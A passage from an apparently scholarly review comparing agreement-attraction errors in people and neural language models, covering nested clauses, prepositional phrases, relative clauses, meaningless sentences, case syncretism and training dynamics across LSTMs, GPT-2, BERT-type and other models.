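The effect of distance on people is less clear. The paper's abstract reports more mistakes with near attractors. In the detailed results, people made about the same number of errors at both distances when the nouns were mismatched, and the difference between the distances came from sentences whose nouns matched. A mismatch significantly raised the error rate when the attractor was near (p < 0.001) but not when it was far (p = 0.14). Zacharopoulos and colleagues analysed the two distances separately, so it is unclear whether the two effects differ.

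The comparison also favoured people in some ways. Zacharopoulos and colleagues excluded 20 of their 54 participants, including everyone who scored below 70% on the main sentences, although they report consistent results when all participants were included. Participants saw example sentences first and got feedback after every answer, while GPT-Neo received only the beginning of each sentence. The test also had only five sentences for each combination of condition, subject number and grammaticality. The drop in the models' accuracy was large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain.

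### One subject and verb inside another

A harder test of structure puts one subject-verb pair inside another, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The inner verb, "holds", agrees with "man", and the outer verb, "are", agrees with "keys". A reader or model has to remember whether each subject is singular or plural and match the second subject to its verb first. If distance were the main source of difficulty, the outer verb would be harder, because it is much further from its subject.

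Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, predicted the opposite, that an Italian LSTM language model would make more errors on the inner verb. They had found that such networks carry number over long distances in only a few units, and reasoned that the outer subject's number would occupy those units, leaving none for the inner subject's. The network did make more errors on the inner verb. When the two subjects differed in number and a phrase like "near the cabinet" separated the inner subject from its verb, the network did worse than chance, usually giving the inner verb the number of the outer subject.

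Lakretz and colleagues also tested 61 Italian students on the same types of sentence. The students watched for errors as the words appeared one by one, and the researchers counted the agreement errors they missed. Like the network, the students had more trouble with the inner verb than the outer one, which supports the prediction. But they stayed above chance on the hardest sentences, though only just (p = 0.028). The added phrase also didn't significantly increase the effect of mismatched subjects at the inner verb, whereas it had in the network.

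In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested six transformers: four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, which, like BERT, predicts missing words. The models were nearly perfect on the inner verb ("holds") in sentences such as "the keys that the man holds are". Adding three words, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", pushed all of them below chance in at least one condition.

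| System | Inner verb next to its subject | Inner verb after a three-word phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Italian LSTM | Above chance, with many errors | Below chance |
| Italian students | Above chance | Just above chance |
| GPT-2, English | Nearly perfect | Below chance in one condition |
| RoBERTa, English | Nearly perfect in most conditions | Below chance in two conditions |

The table lists the worst results, all from sentences in which the inner subject differed in number from the outer one.

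GPT-2 fell below chance only when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds". A below-chance score means that the model was following some wrong cue. Here that could be copying the first noun, copying the nearest noun or favouring plural verbs, since all three give the same wrong answer. GPT-2 did not fall below chance when singular and plural were swapped, as in "the key that the men near the cabinet hold", although copying either of the other nouns would also fail there. A preference for plural verbs therefore probably contributed.

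This preference also bears on the number asymmetry. GPT-2 made more errors with singular subjects, as people usually do. The Italian LSTMs made more with plural subjects, although Italian speakers in experiments show the usual human pattern. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the verbs. In English the singular form has the extra ending, as in "holds", while in Italian they treat the plural as the marked form. If so, a model can show the human asymmetry in English for a reason that has little to do with how people store plural nouns.

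### Whether the models had a fair test

The students in the Italian experiment received instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer. They judged 540 sentences in all. The models received none of these aids. Lampinen argued that this difference could account for the models' apparent weakness. He repeated the test on two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, and placed example sentences before each test sentence.

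Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that, with only two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people and surpassed them on some of the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion did better than people on nearly all of the nested sentences. Eight examples improved both versions considerably. Lampinen noted that two examples contain less information than the instructions people received.

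According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, Lampinen reanalyzed the human data and found that people were close to chance on the first few difficult sentences, even after their practice session. Their score over the whole experiment therefore includes what they learned during it. A model given no examples is more like a person seeing the first difficult sentence, and on that comparison the human advantage largely disappears.

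Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so Chinchilla must already have been able to track both subjects or to learn how from two sentences. It might have picked up a heuristic such as "match the inner verb to the second noun", which solves all of the original long sentences. Lampinen varied the depth and complexity of the nesting, and a fixed heuristic would probably fail on some of the resulting sentences.

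The earlier failures are still evidence about ordinary text prediction. The same review notes that GPT-3, which is much larger than GPT-2, also failed to beat chance on the hard condition without examples. A model can have a procedure for finding the inner subject and not use it by default. The result without examples is therefore more relevant to how models choose verbs in everyday text, but the result with examples, which supports Lampinen's view, is more relevant to whether they can represent nested structure at all.

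### Deeper nesting in stronger models

Newer tests of nesting mostly measure comprehension instead of verb forms. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) gave people and models some practice, then tested them on sentences such as "the man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by "Who did the student like?" People answered 32.3% of these questions correctly, GPT-4.1 90%, and o3 and GPT-5 98%. Smaller models varied widely, with a 90-billion-parameter Llama model scoring 88% and a 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma model 20%.

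People saw each word for less than half a second, could not go back, and had five seconds to answer. A model has access to the whole sentence at any point. Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen that this nearly perfect access to earlier words explains why current models outperform people on so many linguistic tasks. On sentences that mainly strain memory, a strong model may therefore differ from people by making fewer errors.

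However, high scores on this test are weak evidence of structural analysis, because the questions always concerned the innermost clause. That clause is part of an ordinary phrase, "the teacher that the student liked", in which the answer comes just before "that the student", so a model could find it without working out who called or who sat.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked about every noun in the sentence, at depths of one to six nested clauses. They also paired plausible sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, such as "the horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Anyone who answers from general knowledge will say that the horse neighed. The structure says that it trumpeted. Without step-by-step reasoning, three leading models of the time fell from about 80% correct at depth one to between 24% and 52% at depth six.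 On the easiest questions, about who did what, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored as follows:

| Depth | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

A model that followed a structural rule would score the same on plausible and implausible sentences. Without reasoning, one model's gap between the two grew from 4 percentage points at depth one to 38 at depth six, so it increasingly relied on which nouns and verbs plausibly go together. With reasoning, its gap at depth six was under 3 points. The other two models, from Google and DeepSeek, gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so reasoning doesn't always reduce this reliance.

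A model that reasons can write out the nouns and verbs and pair them off. This procedure relies on structure, but the model may not use it to choose between "is" and "are" in the middle of a fluent sentence. Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers, who answered questions about one sentence each. On plausible sentences, they scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths one to four. With three people per sentence, the rise at depth four is probably noise, and we can't tell from the study whether people rely on plausibility in the same way. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may score differently at depth six.

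## Checking the whole pattern, including where people do not err

Some mechanisms produce attraction both where people show it and where they do not, so a model has to match people in both kinds of condition. For example, at an early stage of training, Michaelov and Arnett's models made the verb agree with the noun just before it. They preferred "are" after "the key to the cabinets", which a test with only singular subjects would have counted as human-like attraction. But they also preferred "is" after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet", which rarely cause errors in people.

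A null result, in which an experiment finds no effect, may mean that the attractor makes no difference or only that the experiment was too small to detect one. This makes it difficult to compare people with models, because a model gives the same probabilities every time and can show a tiny effect that no reading study would detect.

### Six human experiments

The broadest comparison is Arehalli and Linzen's simulation of six human experiments with three kinds of model. They trained the first kind, LSTM language models, on about 81 million words, mostly from Wikipedia. They trained the second kind in the same way, except that after each word these networks also had to choose a supertag, a label that specifies how the word combines with its neighbours. For example, the supertag for "to" in "the key to the cabinets" marks it as joining a noun phrase on its right to one on its left. Arehalli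 and Linzen expected this grammatical training to make the networks rely more on structure when they predicted verbs. The third kind was the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and was trained on far more text.

| Effect in people | LSTM | LSTM with grammatical training | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
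| Prepositional phrases attract more than relative clauses | No | No | No |
| The structurally nearer noun attracts more | Reversed | Reversed | Yes |
| With "the boy or the girls", the nearer noun decides | Yes, but weaker | Yes, but weaker | Yes, but weaker |
| "The gang on the motorcycles" draws more plural verbs than "the gang near the motorcycles" | No | No | No |
| "Sat near the girls" attracts more than "sat the girls" | No | No | Yes |
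| A noun outside the relative clause attracts | Yes | Yes | Not overall |
| Attraction is larger in ungrammatical sentences | Yes | Yes | No |

The ordinary LSTMs and GPT-2 each reproduced four of the eight effects, but only two were the same. These counts also give contested human effects the same weight as firmly established ones. GPT-2's success with "sat near the girls" and its failure on the last row both concern contested effects, so neither should carry much weight. The firmly established effects are those in the first three rows and the row on the noun outside the relative clause. The LSTMs reproduced two of these four. GPT-2 also reproduced two, or three if we count only sentences with singular subjects, where people show attraction most clearly.

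The models' overall error rates were a poor guide to where they made errors. With an attractor present, the LSTMs often chose the wrong verb more than half the time, while people stayed below 15% on the same preambles. GPT-2's error rates on these preambles were between 1.2% and 7.7%. On stacked phrases like "the threat to the presidents of the company", they ranged from 1.9% to 9.2%, almost exactly the human range. Yet GPT-2, like the LSTMs, did not distinguish between prepositional phrases and relative clauses, so it made about as many errors as people but not in the same places.

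The results on stacked phrases are the best evidence that GPT-2 uses structure. The LSTMs were influenced much more by the last noun than by the middle one, and GPT-2 showed the opposite pattern, as people do. But a mechanism that simply gave more weight to earlier nouns would produce the same result.

Grammatical training did not help the networks on the first two structural tests, the stacked phrases and the comparison of prepositional phrases with relative clauses. It did increase the number asymmetry and the influence of the nearer noun in "the boy or the girls". These changes brought the networks closer to people, but on effects that have little to do with structure.

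To find out why, Arehalli and Linzen trained a simple classifier to read supertags from the vectors of an ordinary LSTM, without changing the LSTM. The classifier was right 84.3% of the time, about as often as the networks with grammatical training, whose best score was 84.5%. The ordinary network had evidently already learned this grammatical information by predicting words. Its verb predictions still depended largely on word order, so finding grammatical information in a network does not show that the network uses it for agreement.

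The LSTMs' success on the last row of the table is also only partial. In sentences like "the musicians who the reviewer praises", people showed attraction with the wrong verb but not with the correct one. The LSTMs showed it with both, though the effect was about a fifth as large with the correct verb. Arehalli and Linzen argue from this asymmetry that some of the errors arise when the network evaluates the verb, after it has stored the subject's number. This doesn't follow, because the logarithm in surprisal can produce such an asymmetry by itself.

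In the sentences about the waitress and the girls, the correct verb was also harder for all three kinds of model after an attractor. Parker and An did not report an analysis of how people handled their grammatical sentences, so we cannot tell whether the models match people here.

### Eleven transformers and prepositional phrases

Von der Malsburg and Padó tested fewer kinds of sentence but covered every combination of subject number, distractor number and verb. They used eleven transformers from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma families. They compared the models' surprisals with reading times from two experiments by Wagers and colleagues, one with 46 participants on prepositional phrases and one with 60 on relative clauses.

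The models came close to the human pattern with prepositional phrases. The table gives the average change in the verb's surprisal when the second noun differs from the subject in number. A negative value means the attractor makes the verb easier to predict.

| Example with an attractor | Verb | Change in surprisal | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the posters were | Wrong | −2.4 bits | Easier |
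| The slogan on the posters was | Right | −0.1 bits, not significant | No effect |
| The slogans on the poster was | Wrong | −0.4 bits | No effect |
| The slogans on the poster were | Right | Almost none | No effect |

All eleven models showed the large effect in the first row. Nine also showed the unexpected effect in the third, where a singular attractor made the wrong verb, "was", more probable after a plural subject. The average increase was about 30%, compared with a fivefold increase in the first row.

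Von der Malsburg and Padó are reluctant to count this small effect against the models. Few reading studies have tested for it, and two studies of speech did find it. Its size is another reason for caution. In Lago and colleagues' Spanish study, a wrong verb slowed readers by about 56 milliseconds. If the 7.2 bits that a wrong verb adds for these models after a singular subject correspond to about the same delay, then 0.4 bits correspond to roughly 3 milliseconds. Even with 160 readers, Lago and colleagues could measure attraction only to within about 9 milliseconds, so an experiment with 46 readers could easily have missed a 3-millisecond effect.

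The null results with correct verbs are only weak evidence in the models' favor, because the models were almost certain to produce them. A plural attractor adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the probability of "were". Even if the probability of "was", which is about 2%, fell by the same amount, the surprisal of "was" would rise by only 0.04 bits. Any model that is nearly always right will pass this part of the test, whatever its mechanism, unless the attractor also changes the model's predictions for some reason other than agreement.

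The difference between the first and third rows is more informative. Without an attractor, the gap between the right and wrong verb was 7.2 bits after singular subjects and 5.6 after plural ones, which suggests a preference for "was". The averages imply that a plural attractor raises the error rate from 0.7% to 3.1%, while a singular one raises it only from 2.0% to 2.5%. A constant preference for plural verbs could produce this asymmetry, but a preference for "was" would tend to hide it, so the asymmetry probably comes from the nouns, as percolation and Marking and Morphing would predict.

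### Relative clauses

In the second set of sentences, the attractor comes before the subject and outside its clause, as in "the marines who the officer want to promote". Wagers and colleagues found the same pattern in people as with prepositional phrases, an effect only for wrong verbs after singular subjects. The models' averages were different:

| Example with an attractor | Verb | Change in surprisal | People |
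|---|---|---|---|
| The marines who the officer want | Wrong | −0.9 bits | Easier |
| The marines who the officer wants | Right | +0.1 bits, not significant | No effect |
| The marine who the officers wants | Wrong | −0.5 bits | No effect |
| The marine who the officers want | Right | −0.8 bits | No effect |

The averages also hide differences between the models, though no model reproduced the whole human pattern. The three XGLM models did not show even the main attraction effect in the first row. In the second row, an attractor raised the surprisal of the correct verb in the two Gemma models, lowered it in the smallest Bloom and XGLM models, and did not reliably change it in the other seven. In the fourth row, an attractor lowered the surprisal of the correct verb in ten of the eleven models.

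Von der Malsburg and Padó call these results chaotic and conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process such sentences. They also object that models of the same general type make different predictions, which leaves no single transformer account of agreement to test.

The researchers considered whether the disagreement was noise from a small set of sentences. About 5% of their tests should have been significant by chance, but 68% of the tests on relative clauses were. Models from the same family also tended to agree, which random errors would not explain.

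### Two verdicts on GPT-2

The two studies seem to contradict each other about GPT-2. Both tested the smallest GPT-2 on the relative-clause sentences from Wagers and colleagues' third experiment. Arehalli and Linzen found no significant attraction, while von der Malsburg and Padó found the usual effect.

The difference comes at least partly from how they grouped the sentences. Arehalli and Linzen's main analysis combined singular and plural subjects. People show attraction mainly with singular subjects, so combining the two can dilute a real effect. When Arehalli and Linzen looked only at singular subjects with plural attractors, they found significant attraction in GPT-2 as well. Their "no" in the scorecard therefore answers a broader question than the one von der Malsburg and Padó asked.

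The studies also seem to disagree about whether prepositional phrases attract more than relative clauses, but they tested different kinds of relative clause. Arehalli and Linzen found no difference in GPT-2, using clauses that contain the attractor and come before the test verb, as in "the tape that promoted the singers". Von der Malsburg and Padó's models showed a much larger effect with prepositional phrases. Their relative clauses contain the test verb, and the attractor is outside, as in "the marines who the officer want". Their result therefore does not show that transformers have the same asymmetry that Bock and Cutting found in people.

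### Are the relative-clause failures about agreement?

Von der Malsburg and Padó discuss several explanations for the models' poor match with people on relative clauses. One is that verbs like "want" are harder to predict than "was", so the models' estimates of their probabilities may be unreliable. They doubt this because larger models should then have matched people more closely. Instead, the two Gemma models, one of them the largest in the study, differed most from people, and the GPT models, which were among the smallest, came closest.

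This is weak evidence about size, however. The Gemma models also differ from the GPT models in design and were trained on text in many languages, and either difference could explain the result. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise multilingual training as a possible cause but note that multilingual models did no worse with prepositional phrases.

Another explanation is that people and transformers use memory differently. In the leading theories, human attraction errors arise during retrieval from a limited memory, whereas a transformer has access to every earlier word. The two might therefore behave alike on simple sentences but differently on complex ones. Von der Malsburg and Padó also mention that models may have learned human errors from their training text.

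A defender of human-like processing has a better reply, based on von der Malsburg and Padó's own regression results. This reply isolates agreement by comparing the right and wrong forms after the same preamble. The average gaps between them give these rough error rates:

| Subject of the clause | Gap without an attractor | Gap with an attractor | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 3.7 bits | 2.6 bits | Rises from 7% to 14% |
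| The officers | 7.3 bits | 7.6 bits | Stays near 0.6% |

By this measure, plural attractors cause errors after singular subjects, but singular attractors cause none after plural subjects, since the small change in the second row is not statistically significant. On average, the models therefore show the human number asymmetry in relative clauses. The two unexpected effects with plural subjects seem to arise because both "want" and "wants" are more probable after "the marine who the officers" than after "the marines who the officers". Something other than confusion about number makes the verb more predictable there.

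The main effect is also a plausible size. The attractor removes about a quarter of the extra surprisal of a wrong verb after "the officer". In Lago and colleagues' Spanish sentences, which also had the attractor before the subject of a relative clause, the attractor removed about a quarter of the extra reading time caused by a wrong verb. The languages and materials differ, so the match may be partly luck.

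This reply does not make the models good predictors of reading times. Surprisal predicts that people will read "want" faster after "the marine who the officers", and Wagers and colleagues did not find that. The averages also combine models that disagree, and the three XGLM models lacked the main effect. But the failure to predict reading times is weaker evidence about how the models choose between "want" and "wants" than von der Malsburg and Padó's conclusion suggests.

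A defender can also question the human null results. Larger studies tend to find that an attractor makes a correct verb slightly easier to read, while *Representation distortion contributes to agreement attraction in comprehension* reports partial evidence for an illusion of ungrammaticality, in which an attractor makes a correct sentence seem wrong. Von der Malsburg and Padó accept that some published null results may have missed real effects, and base their argument on the direction and relative size of the effects.

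These doubts also affect their claim that no theory of attraction can explain why an attractor would make a correct verb easier. Some versions of cue-based retrieval do predict this, because "marine" competes less with "officers" than "marines" does. But they also predict a similar benefit for "wants" after "the marines who the officer", which the averages do not show, and they do not explain why the wrong verb also became more probable after "the marine who the officers". A general change in the probability the models assign to the verb, whether its form is correct or not, fits both findings better.

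### A model with less memory

If transformers differ from people because they can consult too much of the sentence at once, a model with a tighter limit might match people more closely. Timkey and Linzen built such a model to test whether the limit is compatible with human patterns of interference. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so if each head performs one retrieval from memory, the model performs 144 retrievals for every word, while theories of human retrieval usually allow one or two.

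Timkey and Linzen's model is a simple recurrent network with a single attention head. At each word, it compares the current word and its running record with stored vectors for all the earlier words. It then retrieves a mixture of those vectors, weighted by how well they match, and uses it to predict the next word. Timkey and Linzen chose a simple recurrent network instead of an LSTM because it is worse at carrying information over long distances, so the model has to rely on retrieval. They trained fifteen copies on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, ten of which were also trained to predict supertags.

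They tested the copies on a human experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg, in which participants memorised a verb, read a preamble and judged whether the verb could plausibly continue it. The experiment covered attraction by meaning as well as number:

| Problem with the verb | Without an attractor | With an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The drawer with the handle really open | The drawer with the handles really open |
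| Meaning | The drawer with the handle really cuts | The drawer with the knife really cuts |
| Both | The drawer with the handle really cut | The drawer with the knives really cut |

People were less likely to notice that a drawer cannot cut anything when the preamble mentioned a knife. When the verb was wrong in both number and meaning, the two effects added up, so "knives" misled people more than "knife" or "handles" did.

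To predict the share of participants who would reject the verb, Timkey and Linzen used the attention that the verb gives to the subject, $a_s$, and to the other noun, $a_n$:

$$R = \frac{a_s}{a_s + a_n}$$

If the model retrieves the subject more strongly, $R$ is higher and people should notice the problem more often. Both $R$ and surprisal reproduced attraction by number and by meaning, and the two effects were additive in both measures. The pattern was the same with and without grammatical training.

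The match was only approximate. Without an attractor, $R$ was between 0.53 and 0.56, while people rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time. The single head spread its attention over many words and only slightly favoured the subject over the other noun. The head also made attraction by number stronger than attraction by meaning, but people showed no such difference. Surprisal matched people better on this point.

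The results do not show that a limited memory is necessary, because GPT-2's surprisals had the same human-like pattern. The smaller model's advantage is that its retrieval is easier to interpret. In GPT-2, one attention head was sensitive to attraction by number but not by meaning, and another showed the reverse, so it is unclear which head to compare with human memory.

Timkey and Linzen also tested only conditions in which both people and ordinary transformers show attraction. Every sentence contained an error of number or meaning, every subject was singular, and every distractor was in a prepositional phrase. A much stronger test of the memory explanation would use "the marines who the officer wants" and its seven variants. If unlimited access to earlier words makes transformers diverge from people in relative clauses, the single-head model should come closer to the human pattern on these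 sentences.

### What happens in larger models

Von der Malsburg and Padó found that, with prepositional phrases, a tenfold increase in parameters made wrong verbs about 1.5 bits more surprising but did not significantly change the size of the attraction effect. As a rough estimate, if that trend continued, a model ten times as large as a typical one in their study would choose the wrong verb about 1.1% of the time after "the slogan on the posters", down from 3.1%, and 0.2% of the time after "the slogan on the poster", down from 0.7%. The plural "posters" would still make an error more than four times as likely. In relative clauses, verbs were generally easier for larger models to predict, and size had no other significant effect.

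Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023), in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, also found that fewer errors did not mean a more human pattern. They tested versions of T5, a different kind of transformer that reads a whole sentence and then writes a new one. They trained the models to change the past tense to the present, such as "the professor liked the dean" to "the professor likes the dean". "Liked" has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the model has to determine the verb's number from the rest of the sentence.

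Wilson and colleagues trained models on 1,098 sentences with no noun between the subject and the verb, so the models could not learn from them whether the verb should agree with the subject or the nearest noun. They then added one or two distractor nouns between the two, as in "the student near the deans liked the professor". Among 19 model versions with 16 to 364 million parameters, larger ones made fewer errors, especially with singular subjects. But even the largest model's errors depended more on word order than on structure, the opposite of the human pattern. More training text also usually reduced errors, but did not make the pattern convincingly human.

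All of these models are small by current standards, and there is less evidence about larger ones. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) found that the average accuracy of large language models fell from 94.5% on agreement without attractors to 90.4% with attractors in relative clauses. This suggests that relative clauses still cause errors beyond the smallest models. But average accuracy does not show whether the models share the human pattern, including whether plural attractors do more harm than singular ones and whether correct verbs become harder to predict.

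The inner layers of larger models may also match people better than their final predictions do. Earlier research had found that surprisals from very large models fit human reading times worse than those from medium-sized ones. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) found that surprisals from layers before the last one in larger models matched human reading data at least as well as those from smaller models.

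Von der Malsburg and Padó may therefore have measured the wrong layer, particularly in the Gemma models. But a layer that fits reading times well in general might still not show the right pattern of attraction. Trying every layer also gives a model many chances to match people by luck. It would be safer to choose the layer using ordinary reading data first, and then test it on all eight conditions for both prepositional phrases and relative clauses.

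## Ruling out explanations from vocabulary and training text

A model can match or miss the human error profile for reasons that have little to do with how it finds the subject. It may not have learned that a rare noun is plural, or it may treat a noun as a possible subject because of the noun's form. It may also have learned attraction errors from those people made in its training text.

### Words the model barely knows

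A model can't reliably make a verb agree with its subject if it hasn't learned whether the subject is singular or plural. Mainly for this reason, Linzen and Leonard left out five of Bock and Cutting's 32 sets of preambles. When they ranked all the sets by the frequency of their rarer noun, four of these five came at the bottom. The fifth contained the phrase "Roman city-states", and they suspected that the networks had treated the hyphen as a dash that opened an aside.

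These networks had no access to spelling, so their input did not show that "table" and "tables" are forms of one noun. They had to learn the number of each form from the sentences in which it appeared. Newer models that split rare words into pieces may get some help from a final "s", but it is still worth checking that a model makes almost no errors when the nouns match in number, because attraction can't cause errors there.

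Rare verbs cause a different problem, because models of BERT's type lean towards whichever form of the verb was more common in their training text, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), citing Wei and colleagues (2021). If the plural form was more common, this bias produces extra errors after singular subjects and can be mistaken for the human number asymmetry. The survey also reports that accuracy varies with the subject noun, but apparently not because of the noun's frequency. This does not contradict Linzen and Leonard's observation about rare nouns, since their networks were much smaller and may have learned less about each word.

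### Sentences without meaning

Meaning can also lead a model to the right verb. After "the dogs near the tree", a model might give "bark" a higher probability than "barks" because it associates barking with dogs, without identifying the subject. Researchers remove this cue by testing sentences that make no sense but are grammatical, so the agreement rule still applies. Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is an example.

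Gulordava and colleagues introduced this test for neural language models in 2018. They replaced the words of real sentences with random ones and found that a well-trained LSTM still usually chose the right verb form. In Italian, it did about as well as people. Along with the work of Kuncoro and colleagues, this result helped overturn the earlier conclusion that networks can't learn agreement from word prediction alone.

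Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, compared people with BERT on nine English constructions. For each construction, they made 30 meaningless sentences, such as "the admissions sing", by filling in random nouns and verbs, and took 30 meaningful sentences from an existing test set. Participants saw two versions of a sentence that differed only in the verb and chose the more acceptable one. The analysis included 270 people, who took about seven seconds per sentence, so the task tested careful judgement more than fluent speech.

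People did worse on the meaningless sentences in every construction except the simplest, in which the verb directly follows its subject. The drop tended to be largest when an attractor came between the subject and the verb. BERT showed the same tendency more strongly, so it evidently relied on meaning more than people did. The exception was the verb inside a relative clause, as in "the author that the mechanics like", where people's accuracy dropped more than BERT's. Lasri and colleagues suggest that BERT can get this verb right from the local context, because the subject is the word just before the verb.

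The constructions that were hard for people were generally hard for BERT too. Differences in human accuracy accounted for 61% of the variation in BERT's accuracy on meaningful sentences and 65% on meaningless ones. But the comparison covered only nine constructions, four of which contained attractors. If attractors make the task harder for both people and BERT, that alone could produce most of this correlation.

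The size of BERT's drop is also uncertain, because the researchers excluded the verb "be" from the meaningful sentences they showed to people but tested BERT on the whole original set. If that set was easier, part of BERT's larger drop comes from that difference. The meaningless sentences also used a much larger vocabulary, so unfamiliar words, as well as the lack of meaning, may have made the task harder for both people and BERT.

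Lasri and colleagues conclude that attractors interfere with BERT through word order, which violates the structural rule. This is hard to establish from their data, because a noun like "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets" is close to the verb in both word order and structure. The results do show that a drop in accuracy on meaningless sentences doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule, since people show such a drop too and we don't usually conclude that they lack it. But if a model kept its accuracy and error profile on meaningless sentences, we would have good reason to rule out plausibility as the explanation.

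### Nouns that look like subjects

Many languages mark grammatical case by changing the form of nouns or the words that accompany them. Linguists call it syncretism when two cases share one form. The German article "die", for example, marks plural subjects but also follows prepositions such as "gegen" ("against"), whereas "zu" ("on") requires "den", which no subject can have. Hartsuiker and colleagues tested this contrast in their 2003 experiment and found that "die Demonstrationen" ("the demonstrations") caused more agreement errors than "den Demonstrationen".

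This fits cue-based retrieval, but syncretism has different effects in different languages. It increases attraction in English, Slovak and Czech, has no apparent effect in Turkish or Armenian, and seems to reduce attraction in French. Turk and Neu asked whether language models show similar differences. They used a GPT-2-style model for each of four languages and measured how much a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of a wrong plural verb.

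| Language | Change with an ambiguous form | Change with an unambiguous form | Effect of ambiguity in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | More attraction |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | More attraction |
| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | More attraction |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | No apparent effect |

Turk and Neu count German as a success in their abstract, but the tiny difference between "die" and "den" was in the wrong direction. The English result is in the right direction, but the nearest-noun heuristic could also explain it.

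The Turkish result is weak evidence that the model behaves like people, even though neither showed an effect of ambiguity. The standard errors (1.23 and 0.85) were larger than the estimates themselves, so the experiment did not clearly show that the Turkish model had any attraction at all. It also tested ambiguity in the form of the subject instead of the attractor. Only the Russian result is reasonably good evidence that a model is sensitive to syncretism, and Russian is also a more unusual test.

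### Singular nouns that look plural

The Russian word "vecherinki" can mean "parties" as the subject of a sentence, but after the preposition "dlya" ("for") it means "party" in the singular. The plural after "dlya" is "vecherinok", which cannot be a subject. In the Russian version of "the room for the party were", the attractor is therefore singular but looks like a plural subject. Slioussar found in 2018 that people made more errors with singulars like "vecherinki" than with real plurals like "vecherinok". The effect appeared both when people completed sentences and when they read them.

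Turk and Neu's Russian model did not show this reversal: the wrong plural verb was about equally probable after either form. In one place they describe a small negative interaction in their regression as consistent with the human pattern, but a negative value means slightly more attraction from the real plural, which is the opposite of the human pattern. They suggest that the model relies more than people do on the rest of the sentence to interpret ambiguous forms.

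Bazhukov, Voloshina and colleagues (2024), in *Of Models and Men*, reached a different conclusion after testing a much larger model, the 13-billion-parameter ruGPT-3.5, on 64 of Slioussar's sentences. Pairwise accuracy was of little use because the model always gave the correct verb a higher probability when the subject was singular. They therefore fitted a regression to the verb's log probability and concluded that singular nouns resembling plurals caused more attraction in ruGPT than real plurals did, as they do in people.

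This conclusion depends on leaving out one coefficient because it was not statistically significant. If we include it, the predicted log probability of the wrong verb is −2.78 after the look-alike singular and −2.77 after the real plural, which is no difference. Using all the coefficients from the same analysis, including those for human reading times on the word after the verb, gives these estimates for singular subjects with a wrong plural verb:

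| Case of the attractor | Which form looks like a plural subject | People | ruGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusative | The plural | About 32 ms faster after the plural | Wrong verb about three times as probable after the plural |
| Genitive, as after "dlya" | The singular | About 17 ms faster after the singular | No difference |

The estimates are approximate, partly because the regression just adds its effects together. On this reading, though, the two studies' results are consistent. Both Russian models show attraction when a noun really is plural and also looks like a subject, and neither shows much when only one of these is true. Bazhukov and colleagues also tested a Russian version of BERT, but the results were inconclusive.

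If look-alike plurals mislead people more than they mislead models, the models differ from people by relying less on a surface cue. The preposition "dlya" shows that "vecherinki" is singular, and the models seem to use this information more consistently than people do. This counts against them as models of human processing, but it does not suggest that they lack the structural rule. It is not strong evidence for the rule either, since a model can learn from adjacent words alone that "vecherinki" is singular after "dlya", without finding the subject of the verb.

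### How attraction appears during training

Vocabulary and training text also affect an error profile over time, because a model's heuristics change as it learns. Michaelov and Arnett studied several Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, in ten versions each. The versions had different starting weights and saw the training text in different orders. The developers had saved copies of each version throughout training, so Michaelov and Arnett could test it at many stages.

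The models first preferred the more frequent verb form and then became sensitive to the noun just before the verb. The table shows how a model would choose between "is" and "are" if it strictly followed each strategy.

| Preamble | Always "is" | Follow the last noun |
|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | Right | Right |
| The athlete near the bikes | Right | Wrong |
| The athletes near the bikes | Wrong | Right |
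| The athletes near the bike | Wrong | Wrong |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |

Between the two phases, the model's answers change on half of the preambles but its average accuracy stays the same, so the average alone would not show that it had learned anything. The real models behaved similarly. Somewhere between training steps 128 and 512, accuracy sharply rose on preambles like "the athletes near the bikes" and fell on preambles like "the athlete near the bikes". The average hardly improved until around steps 256 to 512. After that, the models improved in all conditions until the end of training.

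With other verbs, the models went through the same phases with singular and plural reversed. They first preferred "admire" to "admires", and made errors on singular subjects with plural attractors from the start. Later, they also began to make errors on plural subjects with singular attractors. At this stage, with both kinds of verb, the models did badly whenever the two nouns differed in number, whichever noun was plural, so they did not show the human number asymmetry. Word frequency determined only which mismatch caused errors first.

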